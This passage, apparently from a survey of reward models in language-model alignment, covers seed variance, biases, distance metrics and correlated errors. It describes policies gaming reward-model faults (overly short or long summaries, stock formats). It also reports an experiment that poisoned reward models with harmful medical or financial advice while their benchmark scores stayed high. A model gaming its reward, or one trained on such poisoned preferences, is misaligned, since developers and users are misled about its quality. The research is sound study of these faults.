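To rule out other causes, the researchers trained pairs of reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. In their tests, the difference between Llama and Gemma became small at roughly 100,000 comparisons, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from both. Another team's Llama and Gemma models still showed a clear gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because that team's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text.

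If a reward model were trained on unlimited comparisons of every pair of answers, the choice of base model would only shift its rewards by an amount that depends on the prompt. Real preference data rarely include comparisons between answers such as "love" and "freedom", so the base model's tendencies presumably influence how the reward model scores them. Those tendencies can then affect the final policy through the reward model and, if the reference policy comes from the same model family, through the KL penalty as well.

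### The same data and a different random seed

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, had already shown that reward models can differ even when they share a base architecture and data. They pretrained five copies of a T5 language model from scratch, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then trained five reward models from each copy, using different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size.

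On held-out data from the training distribution, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest of the three sizes, their average accuracy was 71.4% on summaries and 69.2% on helpful dialogue, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time. Each model also gave its top-scoring answers much higher scores than models from other pretraining runs gave them. When a policy was trained on one of the reward models, the models' scores for the policy's answers diverged more, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

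This result shows that matching accuracy is poor evidence that two reward models would produce the same policy, even when they are trained as similarly as possible. It doesn't show that one seed produced a better reward than another, because two models can each be about 70% accurate and still disagree on many comparisons.

### Fit with the opinions of human groups

On many subjects people disagree, and no answer is simply correct. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven reward models with human opinion from US survey questions and from a collection of conversations in which people from many backgrounds rated language models. For each question, Elle converted the score r of each possible answer into a probability proportional to e^r, then compared these probabilities with the shares of people who gave each answer. The fit between the two is 1 when they match perfectly.

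The reward models' fit to all the participants in the conversations ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. Fit depended more on the reward model than on which group of people Elle compared it with. But the models largely fitted the same groups best. On the survey questions, the average correlation between two models' rankings of the groups by fit was 0.67, and the best-fitting groups included people from the American South and people with less formal education.

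A weakness of the absolute fit is that it depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose people split 60 to 40 between two answers, and a reward model's scores give exactly those probabilities. Multiplying the scores by 10 changes the probabilities to 98% and 2% and lowers the fit from 1 to 0.62, although the model still ranks the answers the same way. Some of the variation between models may therefore reflect scale rather than opinion. Elle puts more weight on the ordering of the groups and argues that reward models with the same preference rankings produce the same language model. This is true for best-of-n selection but not for KL-regularised training.

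### Faults that a good score can hide

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including the leader on RewardBench 2, for particular biases. To measure the effect of length, they gave each model correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. The correct solutions came in two versions, one of about 171 words and one padded to about 477. An older reward model preferred correct solutions to incorrect ones much more reliably when the correct ones were padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short incorrect solution above a long correct one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, and may have overcorrected.

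All five models also scored wrong answers higher when they were direct than when they began by admitting uncertainty. Adding such an admission to the correct answer reduced accuracy by 22.6% on average. Other biases favoured answers that agreed with the user, appeared in certain positions, or resembled the writing of particular language models.

Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases without retraining. They compared a reward model's internal activations on examples with and without a feature such as length, took the average difference, and removed that direction from the activations before the model computed its score. This worked for length, uncertainty and position, but not for agreement with the user or for writing style. The correction did little harm to accuracy on RewardBench 2, but this also means that the benchmark score is nearly the same whether or not a reward model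 has these biases.

A reward model's score can be even more misleading after harmful training. Puri and Prakash, whose politeness experiment is described earlier, also trained copies of two leading reward models to prefer bad advice. They used 1,000 pairs of answers from a single field, either medicine or finance, with the harmful answer marked as better. The original Llama-based model preferred sound advice in every test pair. The copy trained on medical answers preferred harmful advice in 86% of pairs from seven other fields, and the copy trained on financial answers did so in 97%. On open-ended questions, such as what to do when bored, these figures fell to 17% and 37%.

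| Reward model | RewardBench 2 accuracy | Harmful advice preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-based, original | 83.8% | 0% |
| Llama-based, after financial training | 79.0% | 98% |
| Llama-based, after medical training | 78.5% | 88% |
| Qwen-based, original | 77.9% | 0% |

The last column covers all eight fields, including the one used for training. An engineer who chose by benchmark score alone would pick either corrupted model over the sound Qwen-based one. Accuracy on the benchmark's safety questions fell by 6.6 and 11 points but stayed above 85%. Those questions mainly test whether an answer rightly complies with a request or refuses it, while the harmful training pairs contained plausible but dangerous advice.

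### EPIC and STARC on language models

In 2020, Gleave and colleagues urged researchers to report EPIC distances alongside results from policy training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) presents EPIC and STARC as methods for evaluating learned rewards, and says these methods could carry over to training on human feedback. Yet no published study appears to have computed either distance between reward models that score text.

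The closest example is *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023). It uses CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a description, to reward an agent for reaching a described goal, and it compares this reward with a known true one. Both rewards depend only on the state the agent reaches. EPIC's average reward for leaving a state, m(s), is then the same number m for every state, so the canonical form is

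R + γm − m − γm = R − m.

Subtracting a constant doesn't affect a correlation, so the EPIC distance is simply the Pearson distance between the two sets of scores.

The calculation would be almost as easy for text. An engineer could centre each reward model's scores within each prompt and then take the Pearson distance. Deciding which answers to include is harder. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion answers of two tokens and more than 10⁵⁰⁰ answers of 100 tokens, so any comparison has to use a tiny sample, and the result depends on how the engineer draws it. A sample from the starting policy may miss answers that the policy will give after training. The result also depends on the prompts. A distance computed only on mathematics questions could make Puri and Prakash's corrupted models look close to the original, while one computed on requests for advice would show that they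 had reversed its preferences.

Estimation noise is another problem. Centring requires the average score for each prompt, and an average over four sampled answers typically misses the true average by half the standard deviation of the scores. The reward models are also noisy estimates. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten separate output layers on the same frozen language model with the same preference data, and their scores still differed by more than a constant offset. An engineer would therefore need to know the typical distance between two training runs of the same reward model before drawing strong conclusions from the distance between two different ones.

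Even a precise distance between two reward models does not show which is better. Yu and colleagues recommend these distances particularly for datasets that contain the true rewards, but nobody has true rewards for open-ended text. Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM as a substitute. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies partly with a larger reward model trained on the same data as their smaller ones. They warned that its errors might be correlated with those of the smaller models, so they also used a separate language model as a judge. A small distance from such a substitute could mean that a reward model is right or that it shares the substitute's faults.

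### When reward models agree

The 2020 proposal to cluster reward models and trust the largest cluster works only if the models' errors are largely independent. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) reports figures for two language models whose errors were far from independent. The models judged whether summaries were faithful to their source articles. One matched human judgements about 74% of the time and the other about 70%, but they agreed with each other on 89% of the summaries.

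If their errors were independent, two such judges would agree on only about 60% of the summaries and be right on 87% of those. Since each judgement was a yes or no, the actual figures imply that both were right on about 67% of the summaries and both wrong on about 22%. When they agreed, they were right about 75% of the time, hardly more often than the better judge alone. Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the human labels, since human raters agreed with each other only 73% of the time, but the models' agreement still adds very little evidence.

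Eisenstein and colleagues found the same problem when they trained policies on groups of five reward models. They combined the scores in several ways, such as by taking the median. A median is meaningless if each model adds its own constant to all its scores for a prompt, so they trained the reward models with a small penalty that pulled the sum of the two scores for each pair of answers towards zero. The groups gave better policies than single reward models, and groups with different pretraining seeds did better than groups that shared one. Models that share a pretraining seed tend to overrate the same answers, so averaging them removes less of the error.

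Even the more varied groups of reward models shared faults. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and those trained for helpfulness overused stock formats. All five reward models scored these answers highly. The models were pretrained with different seeds but then trained on the same preference data, so any pattern that caused errors in one was likely to cause them in the rest.

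Public reward models often have just as much in common. Three of the five that Fein and colleagues tested came from the same training pipeline, and many others start from Llama, Gemma or Qwen. Agreement between reward models with different base models, developers and preference data would be stronger evidence, but people may have introduced the same bias into all the data. For example, the low scores for words about minority groups appeared in both Llama-based and Gemma-based models.

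Disagreement is easier to interpret, because if two reward models rank the same two answers in opposite orders, at least one of them is wrong about any given person's preference. Both may still work as their developers intended. Gehrmann points out that reward models also reflect the policies of the organisations that build them, such as which requests a language model should refuse, and doubts that general benchmarks can compare them fairly.
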